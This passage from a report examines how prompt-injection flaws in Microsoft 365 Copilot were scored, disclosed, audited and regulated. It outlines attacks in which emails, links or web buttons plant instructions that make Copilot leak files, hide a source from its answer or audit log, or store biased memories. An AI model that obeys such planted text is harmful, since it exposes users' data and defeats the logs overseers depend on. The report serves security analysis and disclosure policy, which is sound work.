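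## How is severity scored, and what are customers told?

Customers who don't follow security companies' blogs learn about a Copilot flaw mainly from its CVE record, which usually includes a severity score. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that turns a vulnerability's properties into a number from 0 to 10.

When a flaw affects installed software, an administrator checks its record to see whether her company runs an affected version, and uses its severity score to decide which of the month's updates to install first. If Microsoft has already fixed the flaw on its own servers, she has no version to check and nothing to install. She may still want to know that an outsider could have read her colleagues' email for several months, so that she can look for signs of it or reconsider which files Copilot may use.

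### Microsoft's policy on cloud flaws

Before 2024, Microsoft usually did not tell customers about a cloud flaw if they didn't have to do anything to fix it. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that the CVE Program had changed its rules in 2019 to allow an identifier for a cloud flaw if customers or others had to act to resolve it. In June 2024, Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) committed the company to issuing CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers have nothing to do. EchoLeak received its CVE under this policy. If Aim had found the flaw two years earlier, there would probably have been no official record of it.

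The same announcement quotes a newer CVE rule, under which a vendor should publish a record if a flaw could cause significant harm, or requires "action or risk assessment" by anyone else. Microsoft points out that the "or" matters. But its own promise is narrower than the rule, covering only flaws that it rates critical.

Some administrators don't want to read about flaws they can't do anything about, so Microsoft added a filterable column to its vulnerability list that shows whether customers have to act. Hiding the entries that need no action also hides EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

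### SearchLeak's two scores

SearchLeak, the attack that stole data from Microsoft 365 Copilot after one click on a link, has two official severity scores. Microsoft gave it 6.5 (medium), while the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government service that analyses CVE records, gave it 7.5 (high). The change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that they disagreed about one field, whether the attack needs the victim to do something.

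In version 3.1 of CVSS, a flaw whose damage stays within one security boundary gets its score from these formulas:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

Score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

Each letter stands for a field, and the standard assigns a weight to each possible answer.

| Field | Microsoft | NVD |
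|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (*AV*) | Network, 0.85 | Network, 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (*AC*) | Low, 0.77 | Low, 0.77 |
| Privileges required (*PR*) | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| User interaction (*UI*) | Required, 0.62 | None, 0.85 |
| Harm to confidentiality (*C*) | High, 0.56 | High, 0.56 |
| Harm to integrity (*I*) | None, 0 | None, 0 |
| Harm to availability (*A*) | None, 0 | None, 0 |

The impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595 in both cases. Microsoft's answers give an exploitability of 2.835 and a total of 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5. NVD's answers give an exploitability of 3.887 and a total of 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5.

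Microsoft's answer is better because the field records whether anyone other than the attacker has to take part, and SearchLeak's victim had to click a link. Microsoft's one-sentence description doesn't mention a link. NVD added its score on 8 June 2026, a week before Varonis publicly explained the attack, so its analysts may have had little information to work from.

Microsoft scored all the Copilot records discussed here with CVSS 3.1, which has only two possible values for user interaction. Employees routinely click genuine microsoft.com links, but version 3.1 has no separate category for such ordinary behaviour. CVSS 4.0, the newer version, provides one by dividing user interaction into none, passive and active.

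### A larger inconsistency

News coverage such as Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) attributed the gap between the two SearchLeak scores to the click. Another scoring field, scope, makes nearly as much difference. A scorer marks the scope as "changed" if a flaw in one component harms something that a different security authority controls. The impact formula then changes slightly, and the total is multiplied by 1.08.

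Microsoft marked the scope as changed for EchoLeak and unchanged for SearchLeak. Both attacks made Copilot leak a user's emails and files, and Microsoft's records contain no explanation for the difference. Marking SearchLeak's scope as changed would, on its own, have raised its score from 6.5 to 7.4.

Microsoft and NVD also scored EchoLeak differently, mostly because of the same field. According to GCVE, Microsoft gave it 9.3 and NVD gave it 7.5, using exactly the values it later used for SearchLeak. Changing the scope raises NVD's score to 8.6. Microsoft also recorded some harm to integrity, meaning that an attacker could alter something, which adds the remaining 0.7.

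NVD therefore gives a zero-click attack and a one-click attack the same severity score, while Microsoft's scores for them differ by 2.8 points. Neither set of scores is much use for comparing the two flaws unless the reader also looks at the fields behind it.

Copirate 365, Rehberger's data leak through a font, scored lower still, at 5.3 (GCVE, 2026), because Microsoft considered the attack complex as well as dependent on the user. Its impact figure is 3.6, the same as SearchLeak's, so the lower score reflects the difficulty of the attack, not how much an attacker could steal.

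A flaw can have a high severity score even if it requires user interaction. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24307* (2026) describes another Copilot flaw that requires it but scores 9.3, because Microsoft marked the scope as changed and the harm to integrity as high.

### What "critical" means

The public records of the named attacks look like this:

| Flaw | Public CVE record | Microsoft's score | NVD's score |
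|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| Reprompt | None when published in January 2026 | – | – |
| Copirate 365, data leak | March 2026 | 5.3 | None listed |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| ReLeak, sandbox | Public by 4 December 2026 | 8.6 | Not known |
| ReLeak, images and documents | Two identifiers, reserved but empty on 4 December 2026 | – | – |

Microsoft also labels each flaw's severity on its own scale. It labelled EchoLeak and SearchLeak Critical. Copirate 365 was also labelled Critical despite its score of 5.3 (STAR Labs, *CVE-2026-24299*, 2026), while a Copilot flaw that scored 7.1 was labelled Important (STAR Labs, *CVE-2026-26133*, 2026). The flaw labelled Important affected apps people install, including Copilot for Android (GCVE, 2026), so it would have needed a CVE whatever its label.

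This pattern follows from the 2024 policy. If Microsoft publishes hosted flaws that require no customer action only when it rates them Critical, every such record will say Critical, and the label can't help anyone rank the flaws. It does show that Microsoft considered a flaw serious enough to publish.

Microsoft also rated SearchLeak higher than its bug bar would suggest, since the bar normally rates a one-click theft as Important. Microsoft may have had good reasons for the higher rating, but under the policy, a rating of Important could have meant that SearchLeak got no CVE.

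That may be what happened to Reprompt, which also needed one click. iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* reported in January that Reprompt had no CVE. Microsoft hasn't explained why. The flaw was in the consumer product, which could have affected the decision.

When a flaw's score and severity label disagree, reporters can easily get them wrong. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reported SearchLeak's severity as 10 out of 10, though Microsoft had scored it 6.5, and told readers to patch, though there was nothing for them to patch.

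Infosecurity Magazine found two of ReLeak's CVE records still marked as reserved, meaning the numbers had been set aside but nothing had been published under them. Keeping a record private until a fix is complete protects customers, but Microsoft had finished both repairs about three weeks earlier, and Cato had already published the attacks. A company that relied on CVE records alone would have known about only one of ReLeak's three exits.

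### One sentence for several flaws

Microsoft describes SearchLeak and Copirate 365 in the same words: improper neutralization of special elements used in a command lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) repeats that sentence for a third flaw, which Microsoft published in May and which has the same title and 6.5 score as SearchLeak. An administrator couldn't tell from these descriptions whether the danger came from a link or a document, which data an attacker could reach, or when the exposure began.

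The sentence above is the standard description of CWE-77, command injection, in CWE, a catalogue that sorts common weaknesses by the underlying mistake. CWE also has a category for AI models, CWE-1427, which covers software that puts outside input into a model's prompt without properly separating it from instructions. CWE-1427 fits these cases much better, but none of the Copilot records discussed here uses it.

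The categories used for these flaws vary. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists one Copilot leak under CWE-74, the general category for injection, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26129* (2026) gives no specific category for a similar leak published the same day. Microsoft has also changed EchoLeak's category, from CWE-77 in INCIBE's copy of its record from August 2025 to CWE-74 in the current record.

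Anyone who counts or searches for AI flaws under CWE-1427 would miss all of these, and a search for CWE-77 would mix them with flaws in routers and web servers. The description also suggests escaping as the fix, which doesn't work on English sentences.

Microsoft could defend the general categories by pointing out that SearchLeak was a chain of three faults, only one of which involved a prompt. No single category describes all three, though a record can list more than one category.

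### Proposed scores for AI agents

OWASP is developing a scoring scheme for AI agents called AIVSS, which reached version 0.8 in March 2026 and was still at that version in the middle of the year. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it for ten factors that describe what the agent can do. An agent that can use tools, remember things and act by itself may turn a modest flaw into a serious one, which OWASP calls amplification. Spektion, a security vendor, describes the result as a combination of the CVSS score, an agent risk score, a threat multiplier and an adjustment for the defences in place.

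The idea makes sense for Copilot. A flaw matters less in an assistant that can expose only one mailbox than in one that can also search every shared file and send mail, but CVSS 3.1 may give both the same score.

A customer would have trouble using AIVSS, though. It requires a CVSS 4.0 score, which Microsoft's records don't supply and INCIBE lists as awaiting analysis. Customers know which permissions they have given Copilot, but only Microsoft knows which filters were running and how well they worked. AIVSS also requires many more judgements than CVSS, and even with CVSS, Microsoft and NVD disagreed about how to score user interaction. The most useful part of AIVSS may be its list of factors, which a vendor could describe in plain words in the CVE record without calculating a score.

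### The missing audit entries

Customers who want to know whether anyone used a flaw against their company will start with its audit log, but in the summer of 2025 that log turned out to have a gap.

Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, noticed on 4 July that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording that it had opened it. He could trigger this by asking Copilot not to link to the file. A departing employee could have used the flaw to read confidential files unnoticed. Korman found it by accident while testing his own company's product, so entries had probably also gone missing in companies where nobody was trying to hide anything. After Pistachio published his account, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier.

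Microsoft told Korman on 2 August that a full fix would arrive on the 17th. When he asked about a CVE, staff replied that Microsoft issues them only when customers need to act. Microsoft had dropped that policy in June 2024, and Korman sent them the page showing the change. They then explained that they had rated the flaw Important rather than Critical. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers.

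Korman accepts that the decision followed Microsoft's policy, but he thinks the policy misreads the CVE rule, and he has a strong case. The rule covers flaws that require a risk assessment by someone other than the vendor. Repairing the log in August did not restore the entries missing from July. A hospital that uses the log to show who has seen patients' records, or an employer that has used it to clear someone of taking files, would need to know that the log was incomplete in order to assess its own risk, which Microsoft can't do for it.

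Microsoft could have told people without a CVE, by sending a notice to the administrators of companies that used Copilot with the dates and the kinds of entry affected.

The repair seems to have worked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test in which the author asked for a summary with no link or reference, and the log still listed the files. Because the problem had been intermittent, one successful test is encouraging but not conclusive.

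### What customers can check

According to Microsoft's documentation, the current log records who used Copilot in each exchange, when, and in which program. It also lists the emails, files and other material that Copilot used for its answer. One field marks any item in which Microsoft's filter detected a cross-prompt injection, and another marks an attempted jailbreak.

If the bakery chain becomes suspicious of the mill's price list, its administrator can search for every exchange in which Copilot read that file and see what else Copilot read for the same answer. If those sources include other suppliers' confidential quotes, she can then check the answer's text for an odd link or image address.

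That text isn't in the audit log, which holds only an identifier for each message. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* gives two reasons for keeping sensitive content out. Administrators could otherwise read their colleagues' conversations, and so could anyone who broke into an administrator's account. Microsoft keeps the text in compliance records in each user's mailbox, and a programming interface also provides the history. Office 365 for IT Pros found part of one such record encoded in base64. Base64 is easy to decode, but an ordinary word search might miss text stored that way.

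This kind of search works if the administrator already suspects a particular file. If she doesn't, she might start with the injection field, but it only finds attacks that Microsoft's filter detected. EchoLeak and ReLeak succeeded because they got past the filter.

EchoLeak could have been especially hard to trace. The attacker's email told Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, and Korman found that a similar request could remove a file from the log. Korman's tests involved files, so it isn't clear that an email would have disappeared from the log too. Bargury had reported the logging gap in 2024, so it was probably open the whole time Aim was studying EchoLeak.

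The customer's own network records would not have helped much either. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both relayed the data through a Microsoft service, so the customer would have seen only traffic to Microsoft. The request that proved the theft would have been in Microsoft's logs.

Attacks that start with a link are easier to look for because the link contains the attacker's instructions. After SearchLeak, Varonis advised companies to search for Copilot links that contain encoded instructions. Companies can search their email and web traffic records for these links, but only as far back as they keep those records. Microsoft's advisory doesn't give the date the flaw first appeared.

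### What "no evidence of exploitation" can establish

Everyone who has commented publicly on these attacks agrees that there are no known cases of their use against a customer. These commentators have very different views of the evidence.

Microsoft, which runs the servers, marked SearchLeak as not exploited. Cato said it was not aware of any customers affected by ReLeak, but it can't see Microsoft's logs, so it was unlikely to know. iTnews said only that there had been no reports of Reprompt being exploited.

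The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds its own assessment to many CVE records. It recorded exploitation as "none" for EchoLeak three days after the record became public, and for Copirate 365 after two days. GCVE's copy of the EchoLeak record, updated in November 2026, still has the assessment from June 2025. These entries show that CISA knew of no attacks that week. They aren't the result of an investigation into the months before the fix. (CISA's other judgements are also hard to reconcile. It rated the technical impact of Copirate 365 as total and, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42824*, that of SearchLeak as partial, though Microsoft gave the two the same impact.)

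How reassuring it is to find nothing depends on how likely the search was to find something. Let *e* be the chance, before anyone looks, that an attacker used the flaw, and *d* the chance that the search would detect it if so. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that an attack took place is

*e*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ed*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *e* is 10%. If the search would catch nine attacks in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to 1.1%. If it would catch only two in ten, the chance is still 8.2%, so the customer has learned almost nothing from the search.

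For a leak through Bing or Teams, *d* could be high because Microsoft would know which addresses its services had fetched and could look for long strings of encoded text. For an instruction planted in Copilot's memory, *d* could be very low because Microsoft's documentation indicated that memory actions leave no audit entries. Microsoft's records have "No" in the same field for any unexploited flaw, regardless of what kind of search was done.

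Microsoft could fix this by stating in each record, in two or three sentences, which logs its staff searched, for which dates, and what they were looking for. It would not have to explain the attack. Customers could then judge whether "no evidence" meant that Microsoft had looked carefully or that nobody had reported anything.

Forecasts of future attacks are even less useful here. EPSS, which estimates the chance of seeing a flaw exploited within the next 30 days, put EchoLeak at 7.2% on 16 November 2026, about 18 months after Microsoft had finished fixing it. Someone may well try the old email on Copilot, but customers have no reason to act on the score.

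According to TechInformed, Microsoft warned security teams in March 2026 guidance that prompt abuse can leave no obvious trace, and that attempts to reach sensitive information may go unnoticed without proper logging. The same caution applies to Microsoft's statements about its own products.

### Instructions found in real use

Outsiders plant instructions in people's assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its researchers had found over 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, meant to influence what AI assistants remember. The researchers found them in web addresses that appeared in email traffic over 60 days.

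Companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites. Clicking it opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt was a request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Some prompts also included passages of advertising copy. The companies were all real businesses, including a security vendor, and they could get the button from free tools marketed as a way to help websites appear in AI answers.

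This is roughly what the flour mill did with its price list, except that a successful instruction would stay in the assistant's memory and affect later conversations too. Microsoft is particularly concerned about prompts from health and financial sites, where a biased answer could do real harm.

Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants followed the instructions. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviour in Copilot. The true number of companies is probably higher than 31, because the researchers looked at links in email, and most people would see such a button on a web page.

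The finding is evidence that these techniques are used outside researchers' demonstrations, though it doesn't show that anyone has used a prompt injection to steal data from Copilot. Microsoft found the advertisers because their instructions were in plain words in a web address. A search like that would not find a thief who put instructions in an ordinary-looking email.

Customers can repeat the search using queries Microsoft published. These look through up to 30 days of a company's email, Teams messages and link clicks for web addresses that lead to an AI assistant and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted". Users of Microsoft 365 Copilot can also read the list of saved memories in its settings and delete any they don't recognise. Reading that list may be a better way to check for a planted memory than using the audit log.

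## What do laws and public bodies require, and what do they leave out?

Microsoft published most of its Copilot records under its own policy. Several laws require companies to report security problems, but nearly all of these duties begin only after an attack or other harm.

A hypothetical example shows where each duty starts. In January, a researcher finds that an email can make a hosted document assistant send an employee's files to an outsider without anyone clicking anything. She reports the flaw privately to the vendor, which fixes it on its servers in June. Nobody finds any sign of an attack. One of the vendor's customers for the assistant is a bakery chain with shops in France and the United States.

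### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU law closest to this case is the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security rules for software and connected devices sold there. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Until then, as Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues explain in *Get Ready* (2026), disclosure had depended mainly on companies sharing information voluntarily.

A manufacturer must report a vulnerability when it learns that attackers are exploiting it. The report goes through a single online platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It has three stages:

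1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware, the manufacturer sends an early warning. This lists the EU countries where it knows the product is available.
2. Within 72 hours, it describes the product, the flaw and the exploit in general terms, along with any steps that it has taken or that users can take.
3. Within 14 days of a fix becoming available, it sends a final report on the flaw's severity and impact, the fix, and any attacker it knows about.

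The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but the Act sets no deadline in hours. If the manufacturer takes too long, the CSIRT may inform users itself.

Suppose an attacker had used the flaw and the vendor had noticed at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The early warning would be due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notice by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Microsoft took 140 days to close the data leak Rehberger reported in Copilot, and at that pace the final report would not be due until day 154.

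In the hypothetical case, though, there was no attack, so the vendor has nothing to report. TechTarget notes that the duty excludes vulnerabilities patched before exploitation. The Act also requires reports of severe incidents, including those "capable of" weakening a product's protection of sensitive data, but a flaw that nobody has used is hard to describe as an incident.

The deadlines start when the manufacturer learns of an attack. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, manufacturers can learn of one from a customer's complaint or a news story, but they don't have to search their old products for attacks. A vendor that keeps few records of what its assistant did is less likely to discover an attack, and so less likely to have to report one.

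The researcher and the vendor may both report the flaw voluntarily if the assistant counts as a product under the Act. The CSIRT must keep their information confidential, but it may deal with mandatory reports first.

### Is a hosted assistant a product?

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", and a website or cloud service isn't automatically one. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that software normally qualifies only if users receive it and run it on their own systems. Software that runs on the vendor's servers regularly falls outside the Act.

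The main exception is for remote processing that a product needs to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer developed the remote software or had it developed. The Act's recitals give the example of a phone app that relies on a database run by the same company.

The European Commission published guidance on these boundaries in July 2026. Under the guidance, as summarised in Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Act covers downloaded apps and browser extensions, but not web applications used only through a browser, unless they support a product's functions. The guidance is non-binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to rely on it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026*, 2026).

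If the bakery's staff can use the assistant only in a browser, the Act probably doesn't apply. If the vendor also sells an email program with an assistant button, the Act probably covers the vendor's server software because the button does nothing without it, even though the flaw and the server could be identical in both cases.

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word and Outlook, which many people install, so there is a good argument that the Act covers it. But EchoLeak's CVE record describes Copilot as an exclusively hosted service. The recitals don't mention AI assistants, and a regulator might interpret the Act's scope differently.

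### Other EU laws

The Cyber Resilience Act leaves cloud services as such to the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), which each member state implements through its own law. The directive covers cloud providers of medium size or larger, so a small start-up's assistant could fall outside both the Act and the directive.

Under NIS 2, a provider must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. According to the test reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the provider, or considerable damage to others. Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive* gives the financial threshold as €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower. Advisera's *Article 7* lists further tests for cloud providers, such as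 a complete outage of more than 30 minutes.

Springlex's *Article 7 Significant incidents with regard to cloud computing service providers* (2024) reproduces the definition of an incident as an event that compromises data or services. In the hypothetical case, the only data that left the assistant was a secret the researcher had planted in her own test account, so the vendor has no incident to report.

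One duty in NIS 2 might help the bakery. Where appropriate, providers must tell customers about a significant cyber threat itself. Between January and June, the unfixed zero-click flaw could reasonably have counted as such a threat. But the vendor could reply that a warning wasn't appropriate because it would have alerted attackers before the flaw was fixed.

Data-breach law applies only if someone's data was compromised. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the bakery is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use its employees' and customers' data, and the vendor is its processor. After a personal data breach, the vendor must tell the bakery without undue delay. The bakery then has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. The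 GDPR defines a breach by its result, such as unauthorised access or disclosure. A flaw that exposed the files to outsiders for five months would not meet that definition if no outsider read them.

The EU's AI Act also has security and incident-reporting rules, aimed mainly at high-risk systems. Providers must protect these systems against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the systems behave. They must also report serious incidents, meaning those that lead to harms such as injury, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. An assistant that summarises email isn't normally high-risk, but one that the bakery used to rank job applicants could be, because the Act lists employment as a high-risk use.

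Even then, the bakery would have to wait for the rules to apply. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, obligations for the listed high-risk uses now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws begin on 2 August 2028.

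### United States

No general federal law requires a vendor to report an unexploited flaw in its own service. The broadest planned reporting duty comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). *Policy Pulse* (2026), a disclose.io bulletin on vulnerability disclosure, estimates that it will cover more than 300,000 organisations in 16 sectors. They will have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. In May 2026, CISA expected to publish the delayed final rule that month. The duty does not extend to a researcher's report of a flaw, because such a report is not an incident.

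Every US state has a data breach law, and these laws generally require a company to notify residents when someone has obtained certain kinds of personal data, such as Social Security numbers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines these incidents in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it wouldn't cover a leak of office email.

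The following table compares the hypothetical flaw with the same flaw after an attacker has used it to steal the bakery's files.

| Law | Never exploited | Used to steal the bakery's files |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | No report | Vendor warns the CSIRT and ENISA within 24 hours and informs affected users, if the assistant is a covered product |
| NIS 2 | No report, but possibly a warning to customers | Vendor sends a warning within 24 hours, if the incident is significant |
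| GDPR | No report | Vendor tells the bakery, which may have to tell the authority and the people affected |
| AI Act | No report | Probably no report, unless the system is high-risk and the harm serious |
| CIRCIA | No report | Report within 72 hours once the rule applies, if a covered organisation suffers a substantial incident |
| US state breach laws | No report | Bakery notifies residents whose listed data the attacker obtained |

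Whether a vendor must report a flaw under these laws therefore depends more on what attackers do than on what the vendor does. If no attacker finds the flaw, a vendor that ignores the researcher for a year has no more to report than one that fixes it overnight.

A vendor may still publish a CVE record, as Microsoft has promised to do for cloud flaws it rates critical. That promise and the CVE Program's rules aren't laws, and neither gives the bakery a legal right to be notified.

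### The British guidance on safeguard bypasses

Britain has relied mainly on voluntary guidance, including its code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025. HackerOne's *Aligning Global Standards* lists robust processes for vulnerability disclosure among the code's core principles.

Later that year, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published more specific advice. NCSC's *From bugs to bypasses* (2025) considers how far vulnerability disclosure methods can help with safeguard bypasses, which are techniques that get around a model's built-in protections. It distinguishes bounty programmes from disclosure programmes and draws partly on AISI's experience of judging a public competition to attack AI agents.

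Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main principles for a public disclosure programme. The programme should have a clearly defined scope, so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should do its own review and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce. For instance, each could have a unique identifier, and participants could be allowed to copy and share their work.

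The last principle would help with prompt injection, where small changes in wording can determine whether an attack works. If the researcher could send the vendor an identifier for the exact conversation, an engineer wouldn't have to reconstruct it from a screenshot.

NCSC and AISI also warn that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. Sorting and managing the reports can take a lot of work. Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that developers therefore need mature security management and a working disclosure process first, or they might mishandle the reports. Someone also needs the authority to fix what is reported, for example by changing the list of permitted sites when data leaks through images.

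The advice leaves several questions open, including how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where a customer will use the model. In the hypothetical case, a bypass would do little harm to an employee whose assistant can open only a staff newsletter, but the finance director's assistant might expose the whole company's accounts. The advice also leaves open how companies should work together on attacks that transfer from one model to another.

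Most of this concerns jailbreaks, but the warning about weak processes applies equally to document assistants. Process quality is also the hardest part for an outsider to check, because a vendor can quickly publish a bounty page without having a sound process behind it.

### What the public registers record

Four public registers might include the flaw, but each has its own purpose.

The CVE Program records vulnerabilities whether or not anyone has exploited them, so it suits the hypothetical case best. But the record often depends on the vendor and is becoming less detailed. According to *Policy Pulse*, the US National Vulnerability Database has concentrated since 15 April 2026 on flaws that attackers are known to use, software used by the federal government, and other critical software. It no longer routinely gives other flaws its own severity score. Microsoft's products probably still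 qualify because the government uses them, and SearchLeak received a separate score in June. A flaw in a small company's email assistant might have only the vendor's score.

CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities wouldn't include the hypothetical flaw, since no attacker is known to have used it. Because it lists only exploited flaws, the catalogue is useful for deciding which updates to install first, but not for learning how often researchers find serious leaks in AI assistants.

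The AI Incident Database collects published accounts of harm, or near harm, from AI. Its EchoLeak material includes a copy of Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025), stored as report 5329. The article explains the attack and reports that no customers are known to have been compromised. It is more informative than Microsoft's one-sentence CVE description. But the database relies on press coverage here, so it may have no record of a flaw that no journalist covers.

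The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news reports about AI into incidents, which involve actual harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* covers CoSnitch, the flaw that let a link run a prompt in Copilot and plant false memories. The monitor labels it an incident because researchers had demonstrated the attack, "indicating realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm".

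That reasoning removes the distinction it is meant to apply. A demonstration on a researcher's own account shows what an attacker could do, so it counts as a hazard. No known attacks have used CoSnitch. The entry also lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as affected, although Varonis attacked the consumer product.

An AI system wrote the summary and the explanation, and the page labels them as AI-generated. It also warns readers not to treat its contents as the official views of the OECD. But someone who downloads the monitor's data to count incidents may never see these warnings. They would then count CoSnitch as a case in which AI harmed people or companies, when it was a serious flaw that stayed open for more than seven months with no known victim.

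### Is the researcher protected?

The researcher in the hypothetical case used two of her own accounts and stole only a secret she had planted. That keeps her legal risk low but doesn't remove it, because computer misuse laws generally depend on whether the system's owner authorised the access. A vendor's terms of service may forbid the kind of testing she did.

Since May 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Policy Pulse* points out that the policy doesn't bind courts or change state law, and that a company can still sue. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no statutory defence for researchers. The CyberUp Campaign wants one based on four tests: whether the benefit outweighed the harm, whether the actions were proportionate, what the researcher intended, and whether she was competent.

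The campaign calls Britain the only major western economy without such a defence and counts the United States among the countries that protect researchers. This overstates the US protection, which is a prosecution policy that a later administration could withdraw.

Section 1201 of US copyright law can also cause trouble for researchers, because it forbids people to get around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Sending an email to a hosted assistant is unlikely to involve getting around a lock, but taking apart an installed program to see how it filters images might. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and researchers want one for work on AI trustworthiness in the cycle that opens in October 2027.

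EU law gives security researchers some encouragement but little protection. In the Cyber Resilience Act's recitals, the EU asks member states to consider guidelines against prosecuting them and an exemption from civil liability. Under the Act itself, merely reporting a vulnerability doesn't increase anyone's liability. However, the Act doesn't affect the investigation or prosecution of crimes, so reporting a flaw can't make unlawful testing lawful afterwards.

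Where the law is unclear, researchers rely on a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not cover jailbreaks, since vendors often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, and testing for harmful output can violate the usage policy. The researcher in the hypothetical case is better placed because the largest vendors accept reports of flaws that let an outsider steal data.

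Companies have begun to address AI testing. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe-harbour statement for good-faith AI research, which its customers can adopt. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks allows publication, but permission to publish is not protection from a lawsuit.

A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. If different companies supply an email agent's model, surrounding software and mailbox, a promise from the model company wouldn't stop the mailbox company from complaining about malicious test messages on its servers. A researcher should therefore check all three companies' policies before she starts, and keep the test inside accounts she owns.

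### Closing the gaps

The hypothetical flaw exposes at least three gaps. The bakery has no clear right to learn that its files were at risk for five months. Nobody has to report the flaw to a public body, so nobody can calculate how common such flaws are or how long repairs take. And no law requires anyone to warn other vendors whose products may have the same weakness. Adir Gruss told Dark Reading in June 2025 that Aim had already found several similar vulnerabilities in other platforms.

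Near-miss reporting could address the second. On 12 October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, they would include identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. A zero-click leak that the vendor fixed before any attacker found it seems a good example of a near miss.

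However, the plan may not apply to the vendor. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objects that the plan sets no timetable and places no obligation on AI developers. She adds that incident reporting might apply only to the victims, meaning the operators of essential services. In the hypothetical case, the duty to report would then fall on organisations that didn't know about the flaw.

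The clearinghouse proposed by Barton-Cooper and Gleave would notify government bodies and the affected developers at the same time. It would also publish, for each model, the number of jailbreaks people had found, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. The same figures for prompt injection would show things that a collection of published cases can't, because published cases leave out unfixed flaws.

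They also want developers to make more use of an existing agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They ask the developers to publish how much they use it. This would be quicker than creating a new institution, but it would leave out the small companies that build email agents on these developers' models. A shared form such as FLARE-AI could reach those companies if they had somebody to read it.

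ENISA will publish some figures of its own in the trend reports that the Cyber Resilience Act requires every two years. The first is due by September 2028. It will use the mandatory and voluntary notices ENISA receives, so it will include little about unexploited flaws in hosted assistants unless vendors choose to report them.

### The case against new duties

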